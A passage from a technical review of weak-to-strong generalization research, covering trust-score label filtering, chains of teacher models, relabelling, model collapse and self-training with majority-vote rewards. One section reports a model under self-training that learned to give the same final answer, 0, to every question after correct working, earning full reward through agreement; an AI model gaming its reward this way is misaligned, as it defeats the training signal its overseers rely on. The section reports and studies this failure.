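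|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak floor | 43.1 | 52.6 | 4.3 | 28.5 | 6.9 |
| Strong model untrained | 73.8 | 79.4 | 18.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 | 26.0 | 38.3 | 38.1 |
| Labels chosen by trust score | 80.9 | 87.1 | 26.6 | 41.5 | 44.1 |
| Ground truth | 81.2 | 87.0 | 27.4 | 54.5 | 39.9 |
| Recovery with trust scores | 95.9 | 101.3 | 91.0 | 76.1 | 110.4 |

The researchers tested eight strong models on the knowledge questions. Trust scores did as well as ground truth, within chance variation, for five models, better for one and worse for two. Most of OLMo2-13B's improvement over unfiltered labels came from one benchmark, OpenBookQA, where unfiltered labels lowered its accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, while filtered labels raised it to 78.8%.

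With the Qwen supervisor, the trust function's AUC was almost implausibly high on OpenBookQA (1.00) and both parts of ARC, a set of school science questions (at least 0.997), but it was 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. Its average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for trust functions trained on the benchmarks themselves. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this advantage to the size of MMLU's training data, about 100,000 questions.

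Overlap between the datasets is another possible explanation. MMLU proper has only about 16,000 questions, but the larger training collection distributed with it contains questions from older datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used that collection, the trust function had probably trained on many of the questions it later scored. SciQ and SocialIQA would then be the fairer tests. On those two, filtering raised the accuracy of the two largest strong models by 0.3 to 2.5 points over unfiltered labels, a much smaller improvement.

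In maths, the strong models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an answer that matches the label. Only 69% of the labels that the trust function selected were right, yet training on them gave accuracy within a point of training on ground truth. Unfiltered labels did almost as well, but Qwen models can improve at maths even when the rewards have little to do with correctness. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B, which is less prone to this, using Gemma 3 1B as the supervisor. Accuracy on MATH problems fell from 45.8% to 43.0% with unfiltered labels, but rose to 51.1% with filtered labels and 51.7% with ground truth. This is the strongest of their maths results because the weak labels lowered accuracy when they weren't filtered.

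A specialist reward model can sometimes filter weak labels better than a trust function. Training Qwen3-4B on weak labels selected with a 72-billion-parameter maths reward model brought it to 23.3% on AIME, compared with 22.0% for the trust function and 22.9% for ground truth. In another pairing, the trust function did slightly better. But such a large specialist model would rarely be available in a setting that calls for weak supervision.

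The chess results depend heavily on the model family. With Qwen models, trust scores beat ground truth in four of five cases. The larger OLMo2 models reached only 41%, compared with 53% and 55% for ground truth. Recovery makes this shortfall look smaller than it is. Every untrained model scored zero because it couldn't produce moves in the required format, so recovery also counts learning that format. OLMo2-13B has a recovery of 76%, but its PGR, which is measured from its supervisor's 28.5%, is only 0.5.

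The chess experiments also rely on a good deal of ground truth. The weak supervisors first trained on 10,000 labelled puzzles to learn the format. The most accurate trust function in the preliminary tests used another 50,000, as many as the strong model is given in the ground-truth comparison. With 1,000 labelled puzzles, its AUC fell to 0.84. The chess results are therefore weak evidence about tasks where ground truth is scarce.

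### Setting the threshold

In these comparisons, every method kept the same number of labels. For the knowledge questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the target's ground truth to set that number, but not to choose the labels. Someone without ground truth wouldn't know how many to keep, so the researchers also describe how to set a threshold θ on the trust score using a small labelled sample of the target questions.

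For each possible θ, they take the n weak labels in the sample that score at least θ and calculate r̂, the share of these that are wrong. A small sample can look cleaner than the full pool by luck, so they add a safety margin. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one:

$$U(\theta)=\hat r(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(\theta)}}$$

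For a threshold fixed in advance, the true share of wrong labels exceeds U with probability at most δ. The researchers choose the lowest threshold for which U is no more than a target α, because a lower threshold keeps more data.

The chess experiment used 3,000 labelled puzzles, with α and δ both set to 0.1. About 474 puzzles passed the threshold of 0.895. The margin for 474 puzzles is 4.9 percentage points, so at most about 24 of their labels could be wrong for the threshold to meet the 10% error limit. The same threshold kept 16.1% of the remaining pool, and fewer than 10% of those labels were wrong, as intended.

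The formal guarantee doesn't cover this procedure. It applies to one threshold fixed in advance, whereas the procedure tries up to 3,000 and picks the lowest that passes, which makes it more likely that one passes by chance. The usual correction divides δ by 3,000. The margin for 474 puzzles then rises to 10.4 points, which is above the target even if every label is right, and no threshold could pass. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the uncorrected version. They suggest testing fewer thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one labelled sample and checking it on another. Either way, the method needs ground truth from the target task, which the trust function was meant to avoid.

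### Each student becomes the next teacher

Once a strong model has learned from filtered labels, it can supply labels for a larger model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chain of models this way for chess puzzles, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B. At each step, the latest student answers new puzzles, a trust function filters its answers, and the next larger model trains on the answers that remain.

| Accuracy on chess puzzles (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
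|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| Unfiltered, directly from Qwen3-0.6B | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered, directly from Qwen3-0.6B | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered, directly from Qwen3-8B | – | – | 46.1 |
| Filtered chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |

For Qwen3-14B, filtering alone added 6.0 points and chaining alone added 1.0. Together they added 10.1, more than the sum of their separate gains. The chain's lead over direct filtered training also grew with each step, from 1.5 points to 2.1 and then 4.1, but there was no such growth without a filter.

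About half of that final lead comes from having a better teacher at the last step, since Qwen3-14B reached 46.1% with labels from Qwen3-8B and no chain. The remaining 2.1 points come from using a Qwen3-8B that had itself learned through the chain. Judging by the lowest scores in the paper, the test has roughly 14,600 puzzles, so the choice of puzzles is unlikely to explain a difference of this size. But the researchers report only one chain, on one task. They chose chess because it has enough labelled puzzles to train new trust functions along the way, which means the chain uses ground truth repeatedly.

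### How filtered labels can beat ground truth

It's odd that training on answers that are wrong about 5% of the time, according to Lichess, gives a better chess model than training on the official answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest several reasons and test some of them.

Trust scores favour easy puzzles, as the self-consistency filters did with maths problems. Starting with easier examples can help a model learn. To test whether this explained any gain from filtering, the researchers drew random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the filtered set, but with weak labels about as unreliable as those in the unfiltered set. In a separate test, they kept the filtered puzzles and replaced the weak supervisor's moves with the official ones.

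| Accuracy on chess puzzles (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Easier random puzzles, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered puzzles, official answers | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, official answers | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

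Easier puzzles account for most of the filter's advantage over random weak labels in the smallest model, and for about a third of it in Qwen3-4B. In the two larger models, easier puzzles lowered accuracy, so they can't explain why filtering helps those models when many of the labels are wrong. They might still matter when the labels are right, but the comparison needed to test that, using random puzzles of the same difficulty with official answers, is missing.

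Lichess gives one official best move for each position, but others may be just as strong. The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate the high-scoring moves that disagreed with the official one, and many were at least as good. Replacing these moves with the official ones changed only 4.73% of the labels, and accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The alternatives therefore seem to help a little, even though the test counts only the official move as correct.

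For Qwen3-14B, the choice of puzzles matters much more than the alternative moves. With official answers in both cases, filtered puzzles gave 43.6% and random puzzles 39.9%, so selection accounts for 3.7 points of the 4.2-point lead over ground truth. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that selection is the main source of the gains. That fits Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-1.7B, but for the two models between them in size, filtered puzzles with official answers did slightly worse than random ones.

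The last explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which examples push the model during training. The gradients of filtered puzzles were more alike, with more of their total strength concentrated in a few shared directions. When examples push the same way, their effects add up instead of cancelling out. But the researchers didn't test whether this similarity causes the improvement. It could be a side effect of easier and more uniform puzzles.

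The "ground truth" results in these comparisons also come from one training recipe with a fixed number of examples. Qwen3-4B scored 38.7% with 25,000 official answers but 36.3% with 50,000, so the recipe doesn't always get the most out of correct labels.

### When a chain helps

Burns and colleagues tried chains of successive teachers, which they called bootstrapping, with two intermediate model sizes and no filter. In chess, as the strong model grew, accuracy stopped improving with direct training on weak labels but kept rising with the chain. In preliminary experiments, the chain produced small gains on language benchmarks and none in reward modelling.

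The proposed explanation is that chains help when PGR falls as the gap between the models widens. Suppose a supervisor scores 10% and three successively larger students have ceilings of 30%, 50% and 70%. If PGR is 0.1 for a direct jump to the largest student but 0.4 for each small step, the jump reaches 16% and the chain about 46%. PGR followed this pattern in chess, but on the language benchmarks it tended to be higher for larger students. With a PGR of 0.6, the direct jump would also reach 46%, so the intermediate models would add nothing.

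This doesn't fully explain reward modelling, where PGR was low but changed little with the gap. With a PGR of 0.4 for every gap, the direct jump in the example would reach only 34%, so the chain should still do better. The calculation assumes that a model trained on weak labels teaches as well as any other model with the same accuracy. That may be wrong, because an intermediate model has learned some of the first supervisor's mistakes and can pass them on.

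*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found this kind of discrepancy with a different training method, in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher guides it token by token. The first teacher, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert trained with reinforcement learning, scored 39.8%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 53.0%. Yet a 3-billion-parameter model learned slightly more from the original expert than from this student. Every chain peaked about one to three points below direct training, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The paper interprets these results to mean that a teacher with a higher score helps only if it has new capabilities to offer.

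Uzunoğlu and colleagues' unfiltered chain gained one point, which is close to this result. Their filter may be what makes the chain worthwhile, because it uses ground truth at each step to remove some of the mistakes that would otherwise pass to the next model.

### Using the strong model's answer when it is likely to know

A trust function determines which weak labels to keep, while Lang and colleagues' method determines when to use the strong model's own answer instead.

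1. The strong model answers questions with known answers from another dataset, and the researchers record which ones it gets right.
2. They train the strong model to predict from a question whether it will answer correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know".
3. For a target question with P(IK) above 0.8, the training label is the strong model's own answer.
4. For the remaining questions, the label comes from the weak supervisor, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions.

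The adjustment in step 4 is

$$\text{new label}=0.9\cdot\text{weak label}+0.1\cdot\text{weighted average label of similar questions}$$

Every task is a yes-or-no question, and a label is the probability that the answer is yes. If the weak label is 0.7 and the average for similar questions is 0.2, the new label is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. With these weights, the adjustment can switch an answer between yes and no only if the weak label was between about 0.44 and 0.56, so it mainly affects the supervisor's low-confidence labels.

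Lang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen-14B as the strong model, and trained the predictor on ARC. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, compared with plain training on weak labels, the method raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% on SciQ, from 80.9% to 83.4% on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and from 81.4% to 83.9% on CosmosQA (commonsense reading). It also beat five alternative training losses, including the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, in every test, but its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.06 to 2.4 points. On BoolQ and CosmosQA, most of the gap to training on ground-truth labels remained.

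Some of the gain evidently comes from the strong model's practice on ARC's correct answers rather than from better labels. In one variant, the researchers trained the predictor alongside the main task but left all the weak labels unchanged. Accuracy still rose by 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA, compared with about 2.5 points on each for the full method.

The predictor also does worse on tasks it wasn't trained on. Its AUC on SciQ fell only from 0.92 when it trained on SciQ to 0.89 when it trained on ARC, but the corresponding figures on GSM8K were 0.69 and 0.48. An AUC of 0.48 is slightly worse than guessing, so the predictor would choose the strong model's own answers more or less at random, and training a model on its own unchecked answers tends to help little or do harm. Lang and colleagues call the transfer decent, which is fair for the reading and science tasks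 but not for maths.

### Assigning questions to specialist teachers

One of several weak supervisors may label an example correctly even if most do not, and a majority vote would then lose the correct label. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, therefore use the student model to help assign each example to a single specialist supervisor.

They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The teachers used features from AlexNet, an image model from 2012, and the student used features from DINOv2, a much stronger model. One generalist teacher covered all the classes. The next three levels had two specialists with 500 classes each, four with 250, and eight with 125.

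The student first trains on the generalist's labels. It then makes a prediction for each image, and the method chooses the specialist whose output is closest to that prediction. The student trains on that specialist's label, and the process repeats with the next, more specialised group.

The method can choose a useful specialist even when the student's own label is wrong, as long as the student is right about the general area. If the student can tell that a photograph shows a dog but gets the breed wrong, the dog specialist will usually still be the closest match, and its label may correct the breed. If the student mistakes the dog for a cat, the method is likely to choose the cat specialist, whose label can only be wrong.

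To catch such cases, Liu and Alahi train a separate student for each specialist. They keep a label only if the specialist agrees with its own student and that student agrees with the main student. The test for agreement is loose, based on each model's three most likely classes, so each pass removes only the most suspicious labels.

When the specialists were chosen perfectly, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the teachers' combined accuracy by more than five percentage points. The student's choices achieved about two thirds of that gain. With eight specialists and the agreement checks, PGR was more than 15 percentage points higher than with the generalist alone. On DomainNet, where the specialists covered different styles of image such as sketches and paintings, the gain was 14 to 17 points. Liu and Alahi tested only image recognition, where the subject areas are easy to separate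 and every answer is a class from a fixed list. They leave open whether the method would work for language.

Using several teachers doesn't guarantee a better student. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined weak language models into a more accurate supervisor, but the better labels didn't improve the students when the weak models were as small as GPT-2 and the students were much larger. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that plain training on weak labels often leaves the strong model worse than its supervisors when the test data differ from the training data. The paper's method, RAVEN, learns during training how to combine the supervisors.

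### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

Li and Cai work out what the choice among supervisors should depend on. Their analysis covers linear learners, for which training on a mixture of labels gives the same mixture of the separately trained students. In the simplest case, the student reproduces the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest:

$$\text{supervisor's error}=\text{inherited}+\text{filtered}$$

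$$\text{student's error}=A+\text{inherited}$$

Each term is an average squared error. A is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels, because it also cannot represent part of the truth. The student therefore has a lower error than its supervisor exactly when the filtered part is larger than A. This is why, in the earlier example, supervisors with the same error could produce students with errors of either 3 or 6.

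A supervisor that makes large errors may therefore be the best one to learn from if the student filters out most of those errors. Choosing or weighting supervisors by accuracy would nearly discard such a supervisor. Li and Cai prove that this can make the student's avoidable error (the part above A) arbitrarily many times larger than necessary.

Unlabelled data can't show how much to trust each supervisor, however much of it there is. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which two supervisors give identical answers and produce identical students, but the truth differs. The first supervisor's student has an error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. The best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other. Since a researcher would observe the same things in both worlds, any rule that doesn't use ground truth will be wrong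 at least half the time, in one of the worlds, about whether training helps.

The amount of ground truth needed can be small. With m supervisors and n questions with known answers, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{v^2 d}{n},\qquad d\le m-1$$

where v² limits how widely the known answers vary. The number d counts the differences between supervisors that unlabelled data leave unresolved. With eight supervisors, d is at most 7, so 700 known answers keep the extra error below 1% of v². The size of the student doesn't enter the formula, which is why choosing among supervisors can take far fewer known answers than training the student on ground truth.

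With enough known answers, it becomes better to drop the weak supervisors and train on ground truth alone. In an idealised case, Li and Cai put the crossover near

$$n\approx\frac{\sigma^2\,(d_{\text{eff}}-d)}{R}$$

where σ² is the noise in the known answers, d_eff is roughly the number of separate things the student would have to learn from them, and R is the avoidable error that remains with the best mixture of supervisors. If σ² is 1, d_eff is 100, d is 4 and R is 0.1, weak supervisors are worth using up to about 960 known answers.

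In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when they were more structured. They didn't test real models.

In the distillation chains, the better-scoring intermediate teacher taught slightly worse, which suggests that something similar happens with language models. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found a larger mismatch between teachers' scores and how well they taught. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained to reason step by step scored 27.5% on the AMC maths competition, compared with 42.5% for a 32-billion-parameter teacher without that training. The smaller teacher still produced better students on all four benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the smaller teacher's solutions, which set out each step for the student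 to follow.

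## What happens when the strong model relabels data without weak guidance

After a strong model learns from weak labels, it can answer the training questions again, and a new copy can be trained on its answers. This has worked poorly in weak-to-strong experiments when nothing checks the answers, even though the strong model usually outperforms its weak supervisor. The chains of chess models did something similar, but each student taught a larger model, and a trust function removed many of the student's mistakes. Studies of reinforcement learning have had more success with a model's own answers, although training can collapse if it goes on too long.

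### A second version that did worse than the first

In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained models on eight tasks at once. The datasets cover maths (GSM8K), science (SciQ), general facts (OpenBookQA), fact-checking (CREAK), common sense (ECQA), logical inference (e-SNLI), reasoning about time (MC-TACO) and planning (SCAN). The models were Qwen1.5 versions with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and each of the smaller three supervised the next size up.

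Plain training on weak labels worked as usual, with the strong model on average beating its supervisor and doing about as well as separate strong models that each learned one task. The tasks also had little effect on one another. When the researchers replaced the GSM8K labels with worse ones from a smaller model, scores on the other tasks hardly changed.

The researchers then removed the weak supervisor. They had the trained strong model answer the training questions again and trained a second version of it on these answers. The second version was less accurate than the first. Training on a mixture of the weak and strong models' labels gave better results than using the strong model's labels alone, but worse results than using the weak model's labels alone. The decline was moderate, with average scores in the paper's graphs ranging from roughly 60% to 75%.

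Label accuracy can't explain why training on the new labels produced a less accurate model. Where the two models disagreed, the strong model was right more often than the weak one, so the new labels were more accurate on average than the ones they replaced. Accuracy does matter in general, since the best results in another test came from weak labels with all the wrong ones removed.

Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a loss of diversity. On some questions, the strong model gave a wrong answer even though it had just trained on a correct weak label. Relabelling then replaced the correct label with the strong model's mistake, and the second version trained on that mistake. The strong model's answers also reflect what it already knows, so it learns less from them than from the weak model's more varied answers.

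This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from how often the models agreed and didn't measure confidence or diversity directly. Their set-up may also have made things worse. The strong model relabelled the same questions it had trained on, so it would tend to repeat weak labels it had already learned, including wrong ones. And because it always gave its most probable answer, an answer with a 55% probability produced the same kind of label as one with a 99% probability.

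### Choosing weak labels that differ from the strong model's answers

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose going back to the weak labels and trying to select the accurate ones, especially those that differ from what the strong model would have written.

1. The researchers compare the weak model's and the strong model's answers to each question.
2. They train a classifier, which they call a reward model, to accept answers that both models gave and to reject the strong model's answers where the weak model disagreed.
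3. The classifier goes through all the weak labels, and the researchers keep those it accepts.
4. The strong model trains first on all the weak labels, then on the selected ones.

If R is the classifier's score for an answer, step 2 maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agreed answers}}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{strong model's answers where the two differ}}[R]$$

The strong model gave all the answers in this formula. The two groups differ only in whether the weak model gave the same answer, so the weak supervisor still provides the signal. This signal is rough because the strong model is often right when the two models disagree, and the classifier learns to reject those answers too. Even so, the labels the classifier selected were more accurate than either the full set of weak labels or the strong model's relabelled set. The classifier also kept a relatively high share of the cases where the weak model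 was right and the strong model was wrong, corrections that relabelling loses.

With the 0.5B model as supervisor, PGR was about 0.3 with plain training and about 0.5 with the method. For the 7B student, the method did about as well as plain training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the 7B model already performing well and few wrong labels being left to remove. In a larger test, with supervisors of up to 32 billion parameters and students of up to 72 billion, PGR stayed above 0.3.

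Skipping the first stage of training lowered accuracy with all three supervisors. The unfiltered weak labels evidently add something the selected ones lack, probably a wider range of questions. Shi and colleagues also kept weak labels in their final dataset.

### Replacing labels without comparisons

Accuracy also fell in every setting when Ye and colleagues ran ILR without its judge, replacing a fixed fraction of the labels with the strong model's new answers in each round. These answers still came from cross-labelling, so memorised labels can't be the main cause of the drop.

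The result is surprising because the strong model's answers should be better on average than the weak labels. If the researchers replace a fraction α of the labels at random, the share of correct labels changes by

$$\Delta a=\alpha\,(s-a)$$

where a is the accuracy of the current labels and s that of the new answers, as before. With a = 0.4, s = 0.5 and α = 0.15, accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points in the first round. This is slow progress, but it is still progress.

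Either the new answers soon became less accurate than the labels they replaced, or their mistakes did more harm to training than the mistakes in those labels. The strong model's mistakes could do more harm if they are more regular. A small model makes many careless, unrelated errors, which are hard to learn, while a mistake that the strong model has picked up from its training data is likely to recur across many questions. Ye and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest that the cause may be model collapse, a known problem with training on generated data.

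### How a common answer becomes more common

A model can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose that in each round it answers two questions many times, then trains on its most common answer to each. It initially answers the first question correctly 60% of the time. On the second, it gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 30%, and other wrong answers 10%. Assume each round halves the probability of every answer except the most common one, which gains the difference.

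| Probability (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question, right answer | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Second question, common wrong answer | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Second question, right answer | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Average accuracy on both questions | 45 | 47.5 | 48.8 | 49.4 |

Average accuracy rises towards 50% and stops there, because the most common answer was right on only one of the two questions. The model becomes more reliable on the first question, but it now gets the second right about once in 27 attempts instead of about once in three. Self-consistency rises from 60% to 95% on both questions, so it does not reveal the problem with the second.

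*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning. If training rewards the majority answer, the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

A weak supervisor can interrupt the process. If the weak model answers the second question differently, an agreement filter drops it. If the strong model happens to propose the right answer, a judge may choose it.

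### Model collapse

A model can also lose answers when it trains on a random sample of its output instead of its most common answers. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models that train on text from earlier models. In model collapse, as they define it, rare events disappear from the data first, and the output later narrows until it hardly resembles the original data.

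Part of the cause is simple bad luck in sampling. The chance that an answer with probability q doesn't appear at all in M samples is

$$(1-q)^M$$

An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples. If it is absent and the next model learns exactly what is in the data, that model will never produce it. Repeating this for long enough leaves only one answer to each question, and the chance that a particular answer remains equals its original probability. In the example above, the model would have a 60% chance of ending up always right on the first question and a 30% chance on the second. Expected accuracy would stay at 45%, but the model would always give the same answer to a given question.

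Real models also add errors, because they can't represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Training on the real articles lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. Each later model trained on text generated by the previous one. These models still learned part of the task, but predicted the real articles less well. They produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with churches, but the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

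When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 for keeping all the original data and adding the generated data to it.

Keeping the original data is less helpful in weak-to-strong training than in the Wikipedia experiment. The original Wikipedia text is what the model should learn, whereas the original weak labels contain the supervisor's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Zhou and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since adding weak labels to the mixture reduced the damage from relabelling but didn't remove it. Many of the original labels also remained in Ye and colleagues' test. If 15% of the labels change at random in each round, about 52% of the originals have never been replaced after four rounds.

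Modelling Wikipedia text and solving maths problems also have different goals. A model of Wikipedia text should reproduce rare phrases as well as common ones, so any loss of variety makes it worse. A maths problem usually has one correct answer, so a model improves when it stops giving wrong ones. Losing variety is still harmful if the model stops giving the correct answer, or if it needs varied attempts to find better answers later.

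### Reinforcement learning from majority answers

Training on majority answers has worked well for a while in reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 questions and was rewarded for every solution that reached the most common answer to its question. The training used no ground truth or weak supervisor.

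Separate copies of the model were trained on three sets of problems and tested on other maths competitions. At its best, each copy was about twice as accurate as the original model. On MATH and on past problems from the AIME competition, self-training matched the peak accuracy of training on ground truth. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy of ground-truth training. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. It also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

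During the collapse, the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Rahman and colleagues found an example in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on science questions. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's solutions agreed.

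This failure is worse than the one in the two-question example, where the model became more certain of answers it already preferred and accuracy never fell below its starting point. In this case, the model found one answer that guarantees agreement on every question, including those it used to get right. This shortcut works because the labels change along with the model. When Shafayat and colleagues used fixed majority answers from the original model as labels, training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.

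Weak-to-strong loops have some of this protection, because the labels stay fixed within each round and there are usually only a few rounds. Shafayat and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings on model collapse, which come from training directly on generated data, apply to reinforcement learning. Conversely, a collapse after hundreds of reinforcement learning updates with labels that keep changing doesn't mean that a few rounds of SFT will also cause collapse.

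Two other measures helped on DAPO. Holding out 1% of the problems with ground truth was enough to stop training near its peak. Training on only the easiest third of the problems greatly delayed the collapse and reached accuracy comparable to ground-truth training on the whole set. The researchers could pick the easy problems without ground truth, by how often the model gave its most common answer. This method would fail to separate the questions in the two-question example, but on a real dataset the model is usually more consistent on problems it gets right.

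He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with several rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. The timing depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. Training helped for longer when the model's initial confidence was a good guide to correctness. Training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong. Shafayat and colleagues also saw this when they trained on the 30 problems of a single AIME competition. They attribute this to the model soon settling on an answer to each problem, after which every solution earns the same reward and there is nothing left to learn.

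### When wrong majority answers do little harm

In practice, self-training sometimes raises accuracy above the share of questions on which the majority was initially right, though it can't in the two-question example. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), by Wilson, Huang and Huang, cites an earlier method called TTRL, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even the model's single answers were more accurate than its majority answers had been before.

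The example doesn't show this because it treats the questions separately. In practice, one model is trained on all the questions. Wilson and colleagues found that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions in the batch account for the rest. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if other wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

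They compare the update from majority answers with the update from ground truth. With large batches, the size of the misdirected part relative to the correct update approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority answer, s_e and s_g are the sizes of a typical error and a typical correct update from one question, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the correct updates align across questions. If 40% of the majority answers are wrong, the sizes are equal, and the errors are a quarter as aligned as the correct updates, then the misdirected part is 20% as large as the correct update. If the errors have nothing in common, the misdirected part shrinks to zero no matter how many there are.

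In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the effect of wrong rewards depended on which rewards were wrong. The researchers reversed about 20% of the ground-truth rewards. When they chose these at random, the average update still pointed in the right direction, with a cosine of about 1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When they chose them by solution length, the cosine fell to 0.29. With about 30% reversed, the cosine was still about 1 for random errors but −0.13 for length-based errors, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way. For majority answers, the cosine was 0.997.

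Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with majority answers. Of the 134 hardest MATH test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these had a correct one at the end. This is about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce, and the model hadn't trained on these problems.

Training with ground truth still gave better results than self-training. On 500 MATH problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with self-training and to 84.5% with ground truth. The accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points with self-training and 26.2 with ground truth. Self-training therefore mostly made the model give its majority answer more reliably. The runs were short, and the earlier caution about Qwen models and unreliable rewards also applies.

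This work suggests a reason relabelling failed in the weak-to-strong experiments. A pretrained model's mistakes on maths problems may have little in common, but a strong model just trained on weak labels has also learned its supervisor's systematic mistakes, which add up across questions instead of cancelling out. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues measured how similar the errors in their relabelled data were, and both used SFT, which the analysis doesn't cover.

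## Why refined labels keep some errors

A student trained on weak labels often outperforms its supervisor, yet Zhou and colleagues found that training on the student's more accurate labels made the next model worse. Theoretical work since 2024 has tried to establish which of a supervisor's mistakes a student corrects and which it keeps. This depends mainly on how the mistakes relate to what the student has already learned.

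### How a student can correct its labels

Many older theories treat wrong labels as random accidents. A weak model's mistakes aren't random, because it will usually make the same mistake on the same question, so a powerful student could in principle learn them all. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain why it often doesn't. (This is a different Lang from the one behind the P(IK) method.)

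One example is a very crude supervisor that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly, so it doesn't improve on the supervisor, but a student that represents the meaning of a review will find the rule harder to copy. Suppose the rule labels a favourable review negative because it mentions a "horrible" villain, but correctly labels a paraphrase that contains the word "incredible". A student that treats paraphrases alike must give both reviews the same label. If most similar reviews have correct labels, fitting the wrong one would make the student less accurate on the others.

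The theory turns this into two conditions. Robustness means that the student gives an example and its neighbours, such as paraphrases, the same label. Expansion means that correctly labelled examples have enough wrongly labelled neighbours. Specifically, if any sufficiently large group makes up a share u of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must make up more than c × u of the wrongly labelled ones. A larger c means that more of the wrongly labelled examples are neighbours of correctly labelled ones.

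For examples that share a true label, let α be the share of weak labels that are wrong, e the share of weak labels that the student disagrees with, and r the share of examples where the student isn't robust. If α is below one half, and e and r are not too large, then

$$\text{student's error}\le e+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r$$

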